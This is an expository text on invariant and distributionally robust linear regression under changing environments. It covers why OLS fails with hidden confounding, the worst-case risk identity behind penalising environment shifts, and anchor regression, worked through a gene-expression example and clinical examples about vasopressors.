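# Invariant and distributionally robust linear regression when the environment changes

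## Why least-squares coefficients fail when the environment changes

Linear regression predicts an outcome, such as the lactate level in a patient's blood, by multiplying each predictor, such as age, heart rate or current medication, by a coefficient and adding up the results. Ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard method, chooses the coefficients that minimize the average squared prediction error on the available data. These coefficients work well for new cases from the same source, but can predict badly when the cases come from another hospital, laboratory or period. Invariant and distributionally robust linear regression methods use data from several such settings to find coefficients whose errors stay tolerable in an unobserved setting.

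Many kinds of prediction models have problems when the environment changes. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that when a clinical model moved from community hospitals to academic ones, its area under the ROC curve fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. This area measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For younger patients, the area rose by 0.07, but a related measure based on precision and recall fell by 0.26.

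### Environments and risk

An environment is a setting with its own probability distribution of predictors and outcome. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives two examples: data from ten countries, where each country is an environment, and economic records divided into blocks of consecutive time points. The data usually cover only a small part of the environments that matter. A model trained on ten countries may have to predict outcomes in all the others, and one trained on past economic periods has to predict outcomes in future ones. Test data are out of distribution when their distribution differs from that of the training data.

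Write $X^e$ for the vector of predictors in environment $e$ and $Y^e$ for the outcome. The risk of a coefficient vector $b$ in that environment is its expected squared prediction error,

$$R_e(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e - b^\top X^e)^2\big].$$

Multiplying out a linear predictor's expected squared error leaves only expected products of pairs of variables. These products form the environment's second-moment matrix, so a linear predictor has the same risk in any two environments with the same matrix, even if the environments differ in other ways. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) builds its whole method on this fact.

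Pooled OLS fits all training environments together. With two environments of equal weight it minimises $R_1(b) + R_2(b)$, and the solution is

$$b_{\text{OLS}} = (G_1 + G_2)^{-1}(Z_1 + Z_2), \qquad G_e = \mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}], \quad Z_e = \mathbb{E}[X^e Y^e].$$

Only the sum of the risks matters here, so coefficients with risk 1 in one hospital and 9 in the other rank equally with coefficients that have risk 5 in both. A third hospital might have good reason to prefer the coefficients with equal risks.

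### Causes, hidden confounders and interventions

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) use vasopressors as an example in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. These drugs raise blood pressure, and one expects them to do so in every hospital. Doctors give them to severely ill patients, so their use is also associated with higher mortality, and the strength of that association depends on which patients each hospital treats with them.

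A coefficient that links vasopressors to death in one hospital may be quite wrong in another. Among 3,163 patients with a single episode of low blood pressure, Lee, Kothari and colleagues (2012) found in *What matters during a hypotensive episode* that vasopressors were associated with shorter episodes but also with 2.86 times the odds of dying in hospital. Adjusting for measured differences between treated and untreated patients lowered the ratio only to 2.44. Unrecorded severity of illness is a natural explanation, though Lee and colleagues speculate that the drugs may benefit only certain patients. Hospitals also differ widely in how they use the drugs. In *Vasopressor use after noncardiac surgery*, Jammer, Martin and colleagues (2025) followed patients in 228 hospitals across 42 countries and found that the share receiving a vasopressor infusion after surgery ranged from 0% to 18%. Differences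 in the mix of patients and procedures did not explain the range.

A structural causal model makes the distinction precise. It is a set of equations, one per variable, each saying how the variable arises from its causes and some random noise. In the linear case the equation for the outcome is

$$Y = \beta^\top X + \delta^\top H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The entries of $\beta$ are the causal coefficients, which are zero for predictors that do not directly affect $Y$. $H$ stands for hidden confounders, unmeasured variables that affect both a predictor and the outcome. For example, severity of illness affects both treatment and survival. An intervention changes one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. A hospital's new prescribing policy changes the equation for vasopressor use, but not how the body responds to the drug.

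Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, give the formula for what OLS finds in such a model, even with unlimited data:

$$b_{\text{OLS}} = \beta + \mathrm{Cov}(X)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,H)\,\delta.$$

The second term is the part of the confounder's effect that ends up in the coefficients of the predictors. A small example from Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, puts numbers on it. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the activity of two genes and $H$ that of a third, unmeasured gene that regulates both. Let $A$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, depending on the experimental batch, and let

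$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where $H$ and the noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1. The variance of $X$ is 3 and its covariance with $H$ is 1, so the OLS coefficient is $1 + 2/3 \approx 1.67$. On the training data the excess is useful, because a high $X$ is a sign of a high $H$.

### Three kinds of change

Sometimes only the distribution of the predictors changes, which is called covariate shift. For example, one hospital may admit older patients than another, but patients with the same measurements have the same distribution of outcomes in both. If the average outcome is also a linear function of the predictors, OLS with unlimited data finds that function in every environment where the predictors vary enough to determine it, so there is no error for a robustness penalty to correct.

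Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a stronger result for finite samples. When the model is correct, maximum likelihood on the training data alone, which for linear regression with normal noise is plain OLS, is optimal up to a constant factor in the worst case over the unknown coefficients. Suppose the $d$ predictors are independent standard normal variables in training, and in the new environment have mean vector $\alpha$ and variance $\sigma^2$ each. With $n$ training cases, the extra risk from estimating the coefficients is then of order

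$$\frac{\lVert\alpha\rVert^2 + \sigma^2 d}{n},$$

up to a logarithmic factor. A big shift calls for more data, because large predictor values magnify small errors in the coefficients, but it does not call for a different estimator. The guarantee depends on the model being correct. If the true relation is a curve, the best straight line depends on which stretch of the curve the data cover, and OLS on the training data can settle on the wrong line for the new environment. Ge and colleagues show that weighting the training cases by how common their predictor values are in the new environment can repair this, though one must then know something about that environment in advance.

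With hidden confounding, however, the OLS coefficient changes with the environment, because both covariances in Bühlmann and Ćevid's formula depend on it. In the gene example, if the batches moved $X$ by 3 instead of 1, its variance would be 11 and the OLS coefficient would be 1.18. With no batch effect, the coefficient would be 2. The causal coefficient is 1 in every case, so more data from the same batches would not remove the bias.

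A predictor that is an effect of the outcome causes a similar problem. Suppose we predict the severity $Y$ of a disease from a symptom $Z = cY + \eta$, where $c$ depends on how each hospital records symptoms, and $Y$ and the noise $\eta$ have mean 0 and variance 1. Where $c = 1$, OLS gives $Z$ the coefficient 0.5 and has risk 0.5. In a hospital where $c = -1$, the same coefficient has risk 2.5, which is worse than the risk of 1 from ignoring the symptom. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, analysed a model of this form with further predictors that are causes of $Y$. If the values of $c$ in different environments are independent draws with mean zero, pooled OLS on all predictors does no better on average in a new environment than a regression that leaves $Z$ out, and generally does worse. If the mean is not zero, leaving $Z$ out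 is certain to do at least as well only when $c$ varies enough between environments, and a symptom that behaves much the same everywhere is worth keeping.

Causal coefficients avoid both problems, but they can still fail when the outcome's mechanism changes, for instance when a new treatment lowers mortality among patients with the same measurements. A shift in the hidden confounder has much the same effect, since $H$ enters the equation for $Y$ directly. The table shows the risks in the gene example when the coefficients come from the original batches and a constant shift in either $X$ or $H$ replaces the batch effect $A$ in the new environment.

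| Size of shift | Shift in $X$: OLS | Shift in $X$: causal | Shift in $H$: OLS | Shift in $H$: causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 5 | 3.22 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 5 | 5.00 | 9 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 5 | 10.33 | 21 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 5 | 47.67 | 105 |

When $X$ shifts, the causal coefficient has the same risk at every shift size, and that risk is lower than that of OLS once the shift exceeds 2. When $H$ shifts, the causal coefficient has higher risk than OLS at every shift size. Rothenhäusler and colleagues found the same ordering in their example of a shifted confounder.

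The constant risk of 5 is an example of invariance, which means that a given quantity is the same in every environment. *Causality-oriented robustness (2023)* derives which invariances hold for the causal coefficients in a linear model whose interventions add shifts or noise to the variables. With hidden confounders and no intervention on the outcome, the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ changes between environments, but the risk of the causal coefficients and its gradient (the vector of its slopes with respect to each coefficient) stay the same. When interventions act on the outcome, the risks differ between environments, and the gradients stay equal only under further conditions.

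Covariate shift is harmless for a correct linear model, but it does not seem to be the usual kind of shift in real tabular data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ were the most common. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) attributes such changes to missing variables and hidden confounders. The clinical literature often calls them concept drift. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when a sharp shift in admissions towards high-risk patients disrupted models of hospital occupancy. The term covers both confounding and changes in the outcome's mechanism, which can be hard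 to tell apart using only predictors and outcomes.

### The worst-case problem

Since nobody knows which environment comes next, one can ask for coefficients that do as well as possible in the least favourable one. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a set of distributions that might occur. The problem is then

$$\min_b \; \max_{F \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_F\big[(Y - b^\top X)^2\big].$$

The inner maximum is the worst-case risk of $b$ over $\mathcal{F}$. Much of the difference between robust methods comes from their choice of $\mathcal{F}$.

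If $\mathcal{F}$ contains only the training distribution, the solution is OLS. No other linear predictor has a lower risk on that distribution, but this does not guarantee a low risk on any other. In the gene example, the OLS risk grows without limit, with the square of the shift in $X$.

At the other extreme, $\mathcal{F}$ contains every intervention on the predictors, however strong, and none on the outcome or the hidden confounders. The solution is then the vector of causal coefficients $\beta$. The prediction error of any $b$ contains the term $(\beta - b)^\top X$, and unless $b = \beta$, an intervention that shifts $X$ far enough in the direction $\beta - b$ makes this term arbitrarily large. When $b = \beta$, the term vanishes and the interventions don't change the risk. The observation that causal relations stay the same under interventions elsewhere in the system goes back to the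 economist Trygve Haavelmo in the 1940s. Bühlmann states informally that the environment must not act directly on the outcome or change the mechanism that links predictors and outcome.

This protection comes with a higher risk when little has changed. On the original batches of the gene example, the causal coefficient has risk 5, against 3.67 for OLS, because it doesn't use the information in $X$ about $H$. The loss of accuracy can be large on real data too. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, compared models that used only causal predictors with models that used every available predictor. The models with every predictor were more accurate in every prediction task, both in the original domain and in the new one. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that the relation between several of the causal predictors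 and the outcome had changed, so the assumptions behind causal generalisation did not hold. This is a fair point about the theory, but it helps practitioners little, because they rarely know beforehand whether the assumptions hold.

Extra predictors can also help when a cause is unobserved. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection (2026)* considers non-causal predictors that act as proxies for such a cause. A proxy is worth including if an intervention preserves its link to the cause, but not if the intervention disrupts that link strongly enough. Accuracy on the training data is not enough to decide whether to include it. In an example from *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets (2026)*, the predictor with the lower error on the source data has a worst-case error of 3/4 over the permitted interventions, compared with 2/3 for the best predictor.

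Other sets lie between the two extremes and allow shifts of limited size or only in certain directions. In the gene example, a shift of 1.8 in $X$ gives a risk of 4.66 for OLS and 5 for the causal coefficient. The best coefficient for that shift is about 1.38, which lies between the OLS and causal coefficients and has a risk of 4.24. Anchor regression, which penalises errors that vary with the batch, can produce such intermediate coefficients without data from the shifted environment, but the analyst still has to choose how large a shift to guard against.

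## Why penalising the directions that shift protects against larger shifts

The worst-case problem is to choose the coefficients that minimise the largest expected error over infinitely many distributions. For linear prediction with squared error, this reduces to ordinary least squares on a single imaginary environment if we describe the possible shifts through the second-moment matrix. The argument takes a few lines of algebra and shows why penalising differences between environments protects against larger ones.

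### The penalty equals a worst-case risk

Write the second-moment matrix of environment $e$ as

$$M_e = \begin{pmatrix} G_e & Z_e \\ Z_e^\top & S_e \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_e = \mathbb{E}[(Y^e)^2],$$

with $G_e$ and $Z_e$ as before. Apart from its sign, the prediction error $Y - b^\top X$ is the row vector $(b,-1)$ times the column of all variables $(X, Y)$. Squaring it and taking expectations gives

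$$R_e(b) = (b,-1)\,M_e\,(b,-1)^\top = b^\top G_e\, b - 2\,b^\top Z_e + S_e.$$

Suppose that environment 0 is unshifted, like the control runs of a laboratory that disturbs one gene at a time in its other experiments. Give the training environments, including the unshifted one, weights $w_e$ that add up to 1. The average training shift is then

$$D = \sum_e w_e\,(M_e - M_0).$$

We can limit how far a new environment may shift by comparing matrices in the positive semidefinite order, where $M \preceq M'$ means that $u^\top M u \le u^\top M' u$ for every vector $u$. For second-moment matrices, this means that every linear combination of the predictors and the outcome has a mean square at least as large under $M'$ as under $M$.

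Now allow every new environment whose matrix satisfies $M \preceq M_0 + \gamma D$. Setting $u = (b,-1)$ in the definition shows that the risk of $b$ is at most $R_0(b) + \gamma\,(b,-1)D(b,-1)^\top$. If $D$ is itself positive semidefinite, meaning that $u^\top D u$ is never negative, then $M_0 + \gamma D$ is a valid second-moment matrix, and a normal distribution with mean zero and exactly this matrix reaches the bound. Berarducci and colleagues prove their version of the result in the same way. The worst-case risk is therefore

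$$\max_{M \,\preceq\, M_0 + \gamma D} (b,-1)\,M\,(b,-1)^\top = R_0(b) + \gamma\,(b,-1)\,D\,(b,-1)^\top.$$

The last term is the penalty. Without the factor $\gamma$, it equals $\sum_e w_e\,(R_e(b) - R_0(b))$, the average rise in risk from the unshifted environment to the training environments. Multiplying that rise by $\gamma$ is equivalent to preparing for the worst shift up to $\gamma$ times the average training shift.

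The same matrix is the worst one for every $b$, which is why the maximum drops out so easily. What remains is least squares on an environment with matrix $M_0 + \gamma D$. With $G_D$ and $Z_D$ for the blocks of $D$ that correspond to $G_e$ and $Z_e$, the solution is

$$b_\gamma = (G_0 + \gamma G_D)^{-1}(Z_0 + \gamma Z_D).$$

If a new environment happens to have exactly this matrix, $b_\gamma$ is the best linear predictor there.

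*Causality-oriented robustness* states an equivalent limit in terms of the noise and interventions that enter a linear structural causal model. The variables in such a model are a fixed linear function $C$ of the noise, so a noise matrix $S$ produces the second-moment matrix $CSC^\top$, and multiplying by $C$ on the left and $C^\top$ on the right preserves the order. The condition is therefore also a limit on the interventions themselves. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved the corresponding equality for shifts in averages.

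### Pooled OLS is already a robust method

With $\gamma = 0$ the solution is OLS on the unshifted environment. With $\gamma = 1$ the matrix $M_0 + D$ is the weighted average of all the training matrices, so $b_1$ is pooled OLS. Pooled OLS therefore minimises the worst-case risk over shifts as large as the average one in training. In the gene example, where the batch effect moves $X$ by 1 in either direction, it has the lowest worst-case risk over shifts in $X$ of size up to 1. A stronger penalty has to improve on pooled OLS, which already protects against shifts of this size.

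The word "average" matters here, because the average includes the unshifted environment. With two environments of equal weight, $D$ is half the difference $M_1 - M_0$, and

$$M_0 + \gamma D = \Big(1 - \frac{\gamma}{2}\Big) M_0 + \frac{\gamma}{2}\, M_1.$$

Pooled OLS gives each environment a weight of one half, while $\gamma = 2$ puts all the weight on the shifted environment. With $\gamma = 4$, the unshifted environment gets a weight of $-1$ and the shifted one gets $2$. Ordinary reweighting of the training data can't produce a negative weight. Beyond $\gamma = 2$, the fit extrapolates along the line from the unshifted environment through the shifted one.

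Papers measure the same quantity on different scales. In *Causal Regularization*, Kania and Wit (2022) measure the shifts to guard against in multiples of the full difference $M_1 - M_0$, so a multiple of 1 there corresponds to $\gamma = 2$ here. Berarducci and colleagues measure $\gamma$ from pooled OLS, and when one of their two environments is unshifted, their $\gamma$ is 1 lower than the $\gamma$ here.

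An average can also understate a rare but large shift. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, gives an example with two predictors. In environments that supply 90% of the data, the mean of $X_1$ shifts by 1 in either direction. In the rest, the mean of $X_2$ shifts by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both predictors, so covering the rare shift of 3, whose square is 9, takes $\gamma = 10$. But $\gamma = 10$ also protects against shifts of 3 in $X_1$, three times as large as any in the training data, which reduces accuracy in the common environments. Londschien proposes averaging the penalty over only the worst environments. If these are the worst tenth, $\gamma = 1$ is enough to cover the rare shift.

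### Shifts that act only on the predictors

The identity above assumes nothing about causes, so it doesn't show where the penalty moves the coefficients. We can see this when the environments act only on the predictors. Suppose there are stable coefficients $b^*$ with a residual $r = Y - b^{*\top}X$ whose mean square and expected product with each predictor are the same in every environment. The causal coefficients in a linear structural causal model are an example, as long as the interventions only add independent shifts or noise to the predictors. In the gene example, $r = 2H + \varepsilon_Y$, and $\mathbb{E}[Xr] = 2$ with or without a batch effect.

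The error of any other $b$ is $r - (b - b^*)^\top X$, so its risk is

$$R_e(b) = \mathbb{E}[r^2] - 2\,(b-b^*)^\top \mathbb{E}[Xr] + (b-b^*)^\top G_e\,(b-b^*).$$

Only the last term depends on the environment. Subtracting the unshifted risk and averaging gives the penalty

$$(b,-1)\,D\,(b,-1)^\top = (b-b^*)^\top G_D\,(b-b^*),$$

a form that Kania and Wit derive for two environments. The penalty is zero at $b^*$ and never negative. Hidden confounding does no harm here, because it shows up in $\mathbb{E}[Xr]$, which cancels.

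The unshifted risk is a quadratic function too, with its minimum at the unshifted fit $b_0$:

$$R_0(b) = R_0(b_0) + (b-b_0)^\top G_0\,(b-b_0).$$

The solution $b_\gamma$ is a compromise between $b_0$ and $b^*$, and a change of coordinates shows how it combines them. If $G_0$ is invertible, one can rescale and rotate the predictors, without changing the predictions, so that $G_0$ becomes the identity matrix and $G_D$ becomes diagonal, with entries $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_p \ge 0$. Then $\lambda_j$ measures how much the average training shift adds to the mean square in direction $j$, relative to the unshifted level, so $\lambda_j = 1$ means that the shifts double it on average.

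In these coordinates the quantity to minimise is, up to a constant,

$$\sum_j \Big[(b_j - b_{0,j})^2 + \gamma\lambda_j\,(b_j - b^*_j)^2\Big].$$

Each direction now has its own small problem with one unknown. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$b_{\gamma,j} - b^*_j = \frac{b_{0,j} - b^*_j}{1 + \gamma\lambda_j}.$$

The penalty divides the gap between the unshifted fit and the stable coefficient by $1 + \gamma\lambda_j$. Even a moderate $\gamma$ closes most of the gap in directions where the training environments differ a lot. If $\lambda_j = 0$, the coefficient stays at the unshifted fit for any $\gamma$. Ridge regression pulls coefficients towards zero whether or not the environments differ.

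In the gene example, the unshifted variance of $X$ is 2 and the batch effect adds 1, so $\lambda = 1/2$. The unshifted and causal coefficients differ by 1, so the formula gives a coefficient of $1 + 1/(1 + \gamma/2)$. This is 1.67 for $\gamma = 1$, which matches pooled OLS, and 1.29 for $\gamma = 5$. In Londschien's version with weaker confounding, the unshifted gap is 1/2 and $\lambda$ is again 1/2. The formula then leaves a gap of $1/(2+\gamma)$, which matches Londschien's result.

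### When a stronger penalty beats pooled OLS

The definitions so far are enough to work out when $\gamma > 1$ pays off. Take a single direction with $\lambda > 0$, and suppose that the shift in the new environment is $\tau$ times the average training shift. Let $g = b_0 - b^*$ be the gap, which must not be zero, and let $s$ be the fraction of it that a fit leaves open, so that $s = 1$ for the unshifted fit and $s = 0$ for $b^*$. The excess risk, meaning the risk in the new environment minus the lowest possible risk in the unshifted one, is

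$$g^2\big[(1-s)^2 + \tau\lambda s^2\big].$$

As a function of $s$ this is a parabola with its minimum at $s = 1/(1+\tau\lambda)$, the value that a penalty of exactly $\gamma = \tau$ would give. Since a parabola is symmetric, the better of two fits is the one whose $s$ lies closer to the minimum. Pooled OLS has $s = 1/(1+\lambda)$ and the penalised fit has the smaller value $1/(1+\gamma\lambda)$. The penalised fit therefore wins when the minimum lies below the midpoint of these two values:

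$$\frac{1}{1+\tau\lambda} < \frac12\left(\frac{1}{1+\lambda} + \frac{1}{1+\gamma\lambda}\right).$$

Solving for $\tau$ gives the condition

$$\tau > \frac{1 + \gamma + 2\gamma\lambda}{2 + \lambda + \gamma\lambda}.$$

The numerator exceeds the denominator by $(\gamma-1)(1+\lambda)$, so the threshold is above 1 for every $\gamma > 1$. If a new environment shifts no more than the training environments did on average, pooled OLS has the lower risk. The threshold is also always below $\gamma$, so an analyst who somewhat overestimates the coming shift can still gain from the penalty.

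The room for such a mistake depends on $\lambda$. The threshold is close to $(1+\gamma)/2$ when $\lambda$ is close to zero, and falls towards $2\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, which is less than 2, as $\lambda$ grows. For $\gamma = 10$ these limits are 5.5 and about 1.8. In directions that hardly moved during training, a strong penalty therefore helps only if the shift is much larger, but the choice between the two fits matters little there because they barely differ.

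The same argument with $s = 0$ in place of pooled OLS shows that the penalised fit beats $b^*$ when $\tau < 2\gamma + 1/\lambda$. In the gene example with $\gamma = 5$, it beats both $b^*$ and pooled OLS for $\tau$ between 2.2 and 12. Since $\tau$ is on the scale of squared shifts and the batch effect has size 1, this range corresponds to shifts in $X$ between about 1.5 and 3.5. At the earlier shift of 1.8, the penalised fit has a risk of 4.29, against 4.66 for pooled OLS.

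An example from *Causality-oriented robustness* shows how the threshold depends on the units. In one environment $X$ is unshifted and has variance 1, and in the other an intervention adds 1.25 to the mean square of $X$. The average shift is half of that, so $\lambda = 0.625$, and for $\gamma = 5$ the threshold is 2.13 average shifts. This is only 1.07 times the shift in the shifted environment, so the penalty starts to help almost as soon as a new environment shifts more than the most extreme one in training.

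### An example with two directions

The excess risks from different directions add up, and a penalty may lower the excess risk in one direction while raising it in another. Suppose the unshifted fit is $(2, 2)$, the stable coefficients are $(1, 1)$, and the training environments shift only the first direction, with $\lambda = (1, 0)$. Pooled OLS halves the gap between the unshifted fit and the stable coefficients in that direction, giving $(1.5, 2)$. A penalty of $\gamma = 4$ divides the gap by 5, giving $(1.2, 2)$. The table shows the excess risk of each fit when a new environment shifts the first direction by $\tau$ times the average training shift.

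| $\tau$ | Unshifted fit (2, 2) | Pooled OLS (1.5, 2) | Penalised fit (1.2, 2) | Stable coefficients (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 16 | 16 | 4.25 | 1.28 | 2 |
| 40 | 40 | 10.25 | 2.24 | 2 |

At $\tau = 4$ the penalty matches the shift, and the penalised fit's excess risk of 0.80 is the lowest any linear predictor can reach. In the first direction, moving away from the unshifted fit adds $(1.2 - 2)^2 = 0.64$ to the error, and the remaining gap adds $4 \times (1.2 - 1)^2 = 0.16$. Pooled OLS and the penalised fit have equal excess risk at $\tau = 13/7$, or about 1.86.

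Half of the stable coefficients' excess risk comes from the second direction, where they omit a useful association that the new environment doesn't change. If only the first direction counted, they would have lower risk than the penalised fit once $\tau$ exceeded 9, but the excess risk from the second direction raises this threshold to 34. The threshold would be lower if a new environment also shifted the second direction, because no value of $\gamma$ protects against shifts there.

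### When the shift also moves the outcome

If the environments act on the outcome or on a hidden confounder, the identity between penalty and worst-case risk still holds, because it concerns only second moments. What fails is the step in which $\mathbb{E}[r^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[Xr]$ cancel. Let $r$ be the residual of the causal coefficients $\beta$, and let $v$ and $c$ be the average changes in these two quantities from the unshifted environment. The penalty becomes

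$$(b-\beta)^\top G_D\,(b-\beta) - 2\,(b-\beta)^\top c + v.$$

If $G_D$ is invertible, its minimum lies at $\beta + G_D^{-1}c$, and the shrinkage formula holds with this point in place of $b^*$. The condition for beating pooled OLS also carries over for new shifts that are a multiple of $D$. But the coefficients now move towards a point that is generally not causal, and the risk at that point usually grows with the shift.

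Suppose the batches in the gene example changed the activity of the hidden gene $H$ instead of $X$. Raising $H$ by 1 raises $X$ by 1 and $Y$ by 3, so the coefficient that is stable under such shifts is 3, while the causal coefficient is still 1. The unshifted fit is 2, pooled OLS gives 2.33 and $\gamma = 5$ gives 2.71. The penalty moves the fit away from the causal coefficient, which is the right direction for new shifts in $H$. In Rothenhäusler and colleagues' example of a shifted confounder, the error of the fit with $\gamma = 5$ grew only slowly with the shift. The same fit would be a poor choice if the next environment shifted $X$ directly, because a shift of size $t$ would add $2.94\,t^2$ to its risk, compared with $1.78\,t^2$ for pooled OLS.

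In another example from *Causality-oriented robustness*, no coefficient is fully stable. The causal coefficient is 2, and the shifted environment adds a random amount to the predictor and a smaller one to the outcome, with mean squares of 1.25 and 0.06 and an expected product of 0.15. With an unlimited penalty, the coefficient becomes $2 + 0.15/1.25 = 2.12$. Another shift of this kind adds 0.042 to the risk of that coefficient and 0.06 to the risk of the causal one. If the expected product were $-0.15$ instead, the shift would add 0.114 and 0.06, respectively. If such a reversed shift were at least about twice that size, the causal coefficient would be the better choice.

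The difference can be large when a predictor is an effect of the outcome. Berarducci and colleagues simulated two environments, one of which shifted the outcome $Y$, its cause $X_1$ and its effect $X_2$. The causal coefficients were $(1, 0)$, but the estimates approached $(0.44, -0.92)$ as the penalty grew. $X_2$ reflects the shift in $Y$, so it helps prediction as long as new shifts affect $Y$ in a similar way.

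### When little data is available to estimate the shift

In practice, one has to estimate $D$ from differences between sample moments, and the penalty multiplies the sampling errors in those differences by $\gamma$. If a standard normal predictor has 400 cases in each of two environments and nothing has shifted, the estimated difference in its mean square still has a standard error of 0.1, so the estimate of $\lambda$ has a standard error of 0.05. With $\gamma = 20$, an estimate of 0.05 makes $\gamma\lambda$ equal to 1, which moves the fit halfway to a "stable" coefficient that is pure noise. With an estimate of $-0.05$, the denominator $1 + \gamma\lambda$ is zero and the coefficient has no finite value.

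Negative values can also be genuine, because they arise whenever the reference environment varies more than the others in some direction. Then $D$ is not positive semidefinite, and $M_0 + \gamma D$ is no longer a valid second-moment matrix once $\gamma$ is large enough. Berarducci and colleagues deal with this by replacing the negative eigenvalues of $G_D$ with their absolute values.

Published error bounds depend on the size of the penalty in the same way. For normally distributed data, Kania and Wit bound the error in the estimated worst-case risk by a term proportional to the size of shift one guards against and inversely proportional to the square root of the smaller sample size. *Causality-oriented robustness* gives a bound of order $\gamma\sqrt{p/n}$ for $p$ predictors and $n$ cases in the smallest environment. Under this bound, doubling $\gamma$ requires four times as much data to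 keep the same precision.

Kania and Wit also ran simulations with 250 or 1,000 cases per environment and tested the fits on shifts 10, 100 and 1,000 times as strong as in training. With moderate amounts of data, intermediate penalties did far better than the unlimited penalty, although the unlimited penalty would be the natural choice for such extreme shifts if there were infinite data. Its results varied so much in these samples that Kania and Wit reported medians instead of means.

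When the environments differ in their averages, small samples also weaken the penalty itself. Londschien points out that the squared average residual in an environment with $n_e$ cases is too large by the residual variance divided by $n_e$. Part of the penalty then falls on ordinary noise, which all environments share. With environments of equal size, the effective strength works out as

$$\frac{\gamma}{1 + (\gamma-1)/n_e},$$

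which never exceeds $n_e$. With 20 patients per hospital, a nominal $\gamma$ of 5 acts like 4.2 and one of 100 acts like 17.

Sampling error also raises the threshold for beating pooled OLS. In Londschien's version of the gene example, the large-sample variance of the estimated coefficient is $0.56/n$ for pooled OLS, $0.92/n$ for $\gamma = 5$ and $2/n$ for an unlimited penalty, where $n$ is the total number of cases. With unlimited data, $\gamma = 5$ beats pooled OLS once $\tau$ exceeds 2.2. The extra variance raises this threshold to about 2.6 with 50 cases and 3.2 with 20. This is a mild case, with a single predictor and a batch effect half as large as its unshifted variance. With many predictors and weaker differences between the environments, the extra variance can outweigh the gain from the penalty.

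## Anchor regression: protection against shifts in averages

The penalty described so far measures shifts from an unshifted environment, but many datasets don't contain one. Among twenty hospitals, for example, there is no normal hospital from which the others deviate. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced, uses the variation within environments in place of the unshifted environment and treats only the differences between the environments' averages as shifts.

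An anchor is an observed variable from outside the system that drives differences in the data. It is often the environment's label, such as the hospital, batch or day, but it can be a measurement, such as the outdoor temperature. The method needs the anchor only during training, so it can make predictions for a hospital that was not in the training data.

### The estimator

Suppose that all variables have mean zero, and write $P_A$ for the best linear prediction from the anchor $A$. The prediction error $Y - b^\top X$ then splits into a part that the anchor predicts and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the anchor. Anchor regression gives the predictable part a weight of $\gamma$:

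$$b^\gamma = \arg\min_b \; \mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id} - P_A)(Y - b^\top X)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y - b^\top X)\big)^2\big].$$

If the anchor is the environment's label, the predictable part of each case's error is the average error in its environment. Let $\mu_e(b)$ and $\sigma_e^2(b)$ be the mean and variance of the error in environment $e$, and let $w_e$ be that environment's share of the data. The quantity to minimise becomes

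$$\sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma \sum_e w_e\,\mu_e(b)^2.$$

Anchor regression therefore adds an extra penalty when a model predicts too high in one hospital and too low in another, while errors that average out within each hospital count only once.

Computing the estimate takes one extra step before OLS. Let $\Pi_A$ be the matrix that replaces each column of data by its least-squares prediction from the anchor. One transforms the centred data to

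$$\tilde X = X + (\sqrt{\gamma} - 1)\,\Pi_A X, \qquad \tilde Y = Y + (\sqrt{\gamma} - 1)\,\Pi_A Y$$

and runs OLS of $\tilde Y$ on $\tilde X$. With environment labels, this multiplies each environment's average by $\sqrt\gamma$ and leaves the differences between cases in the same environment alone. If the average age is 60 in one hospital and 64 in another of equal size, $\gamma = 4$ moves these averages to 58 and 66. The fit is thus OLS on data with exaggerated differences between hospitals. The usual p-values and confidence intervals for OLS aren't valid on the transformed data.

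When there are more predictors than cases, one can add a lasso penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients and sets many of them to zero. Environments of very different sizes cause another problem, because a few large ones can dominate the anchor penalty. Rothenhäusler and colleagues usually advise giving all environments equal weight in that case. For normally distributed noise, they prove that the worst-case risk of the equally weighted lasso version exceeds the lowest possible value by a term of order

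$$\frac{s\,(\log d + \log K)}{n_{\min}},$$

where $s$ is the number of nonzero coefficients in the ideal solution, $d$ the number of predictors, $K$ the number of environments and $n_{\min}$ the number of cases in the smallest one. The corresponding term for the ordinary lasso has the total number of cases in the denominator, so a single tiny hospital can make the guarantee much weaker.

### From partialling out to instrumental variables

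At $\gamma = 0$, differences between environments don't affect the fit. The result is the same as if one first regressed the anchor out of the predictors and the outcome, which is called partialling out. When the anchor consists of environment labels, this is equivalent to giving each environment its own intercept. In the gene example, the fit uses only the variation within each batch, where $X$ has variance 2 and a covariance of 4 with $Y$, so the coefficient is 2.

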